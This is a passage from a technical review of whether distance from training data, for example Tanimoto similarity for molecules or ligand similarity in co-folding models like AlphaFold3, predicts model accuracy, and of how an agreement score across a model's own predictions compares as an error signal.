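Distance between datasets can still be informative when the shifts differ greatly in size. In *TabMF* (2026), a network represents each table as a vector. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the vectors for familiar and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the loss of accuracy. Nine tasks are too few to show whether this holds generally. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained networks for tables, also reports harmless shifts in data on incomes and hospital readmissions. It therefore proposes estimating the change in accuracy separately.

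### Similarity between molecules

Chemists have long used distance from the training data to judge which molecules they can trust a model on. They call this range of molecules the model's applicability domain. A common measure of closeness is Tanimoto similarity, the number of chemical fragments two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 10 fragments, another has 8, and they share 6, their similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5.

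In *ToxLens* (2026), the average AUROC for predicting toxicity was 0.77 on the quarter of test molecules least similar to the training set and 0.86 on the most similar quarter. The difference depended on the kind of toxicity. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for binding to an oestrogen receptor but changed little for the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria.

*A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* found almost no trend in AUROC with similarity to the training set for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. From the least to the most similar quarter of compounds, the AUROCs were 0.737, 0.724, 0.730 and 0.759. But the test covered only 209 compounds, and most of the 20,793 untested ones are farther from the training set than any of those, so the result provides little evidence about most PFAS.

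Whether error grows with distance also depends on the property being predicted. For solvents made by mixing compounds, *A Leakage-Aware Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Deep Eutectic Solvent* reports that errors in density and surface tension generally grew with distance, while errors in electrical conductivity followed no regular pattern. Conductivity depends strongly on temperature, and mixtures with similar chemical features can conduct very differently.

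A measure of similarity can miss differences that matter. Toney, Farnood and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* that the most widely used chemical fingerprints record only how a molecule's atoms are connected. Two molecules with the same connections but different three-dimensional shapes can therefore have identical fingerprints, and so a distance of zero, even if their properties differ.

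These comparisons leave open whether distant molecules are simply harder to predict. Martínez Crespo, Ribes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *QT-Net* by comparing models trained with and without similar atomic surroundings on the same molecules. Accuracy depended strongly on which surroundings were in the training data, so the difficulty of the molecules can't be the whole explanation.

### New to the model but not to physics

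Some of the clearest evidence that accuracy falls with distance comes from co-folding models such as AlphaFold3. These models predict a protein's shape together with the pose, or position, of a ligand, a small molecule bound to the protein. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, using 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the models' training data ended. They counted a training example as similar only if it had a similar ligand in a similar pocket and a similar pose.

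All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. On 90 ligands from the least similar group, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold3 and 21.1% for Protenix, two of the four models. More training data didn't remove the pattern. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than its predecessor, so more of the test cases were similar to its training set, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement at a given level of similarity.

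They also ran a docking program, which places a ligand using approximate physical forces instead of learned examples. Given the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, it did about equally well at every level of similarity. The least similar cases were therefore new to the co-folding models but not physically unusual, much as the query at radius 2.8 was new to the networks but covered by the periodic law.

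But the physical law was much harder to use than the periodic one, because a real user would not know the protein's true bound shape in advance. When the docking program received AlphaFold3's predicted shape instead, its success again fell as similarity to the training data decreased.

The information supplied with a query also affects whether a model can answer it. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares Boltz-2 with and without a list of related protein sequences, which show how evolution has varied the protein. The list raised success from 2% to 46% on 50 cases from novel protein families, but success stayed at 66% on 50 cases from well-represented families. The model and its training data were the same with and without the list, so distance from the training data could not have predicted the improvement.

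Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested AlphaFold3 on 489 previously undisclosed ligand structures, all for one coronavirus protein. The model predicted about 70% of the poses correctly, and its error did not correlate meaningfully with how similar a ligand was to those in the training data. But the protein was not new, since up to 326 structures of it with other ligands were already public. A distance based only on the ligand would have overstated how new these cases were.

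### Agreement among a model's own predictions

Škrinjar and colleagues' similarity measure can't serve as an alarm, because calculating it requires the true pose. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tried a score that requires only the model's output. They had 25 predictions for each case and measured the distance from each predicted pose to its three nearest neighbours among the other predictions:

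agreement = 1 − average of [min(distance, 2 Å) / 2 Å]

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre. If every pose has three others 0.2 Å away, the score is 0.9. If no two poses lie within 2 Å of each other, it is 0. The score still uses nearest-neighbour distances, but they are between the model's answers instead of between the input and the training data.

Averaged over seven models, agreement predicted whether the top-ranked pose was correct with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.771 for similarity to the training data, even though the similarity measure used the true pose. The next table gives the share of top-ranked poses that were correct in the highest- and lowest-scoring tenths of cases:

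| Score | Highest tenth | Lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among predictions | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| Model's own confidence | 92.1% | 27.3% |
| Ligand's Tanimoto similarity to training data | 80.8% | 24.9% |

When agreement was high and similarity to the training data was low, 82.4% of the top-ranked poses were correct, compared with only 30.7% when agreement was low and similarity was high. Structure 7LY6 had a similarity of only 4.6%, but every model got all 25 poses right. Structure 7UY4 had a similarity of 90.2%, but four of the six models tested on it produced no correct pose.

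Agreement can also be misleading, because a model can repeatedly produce the same wrong answer. In the periodic experiment, the six networks' predictions differed by only about a quarter of their error. On Rocha and colleagues' second function, ordinary networks' predictions differed by just 9% of their error at unseen radii, because they all extended similar straight lines beyond the training data.
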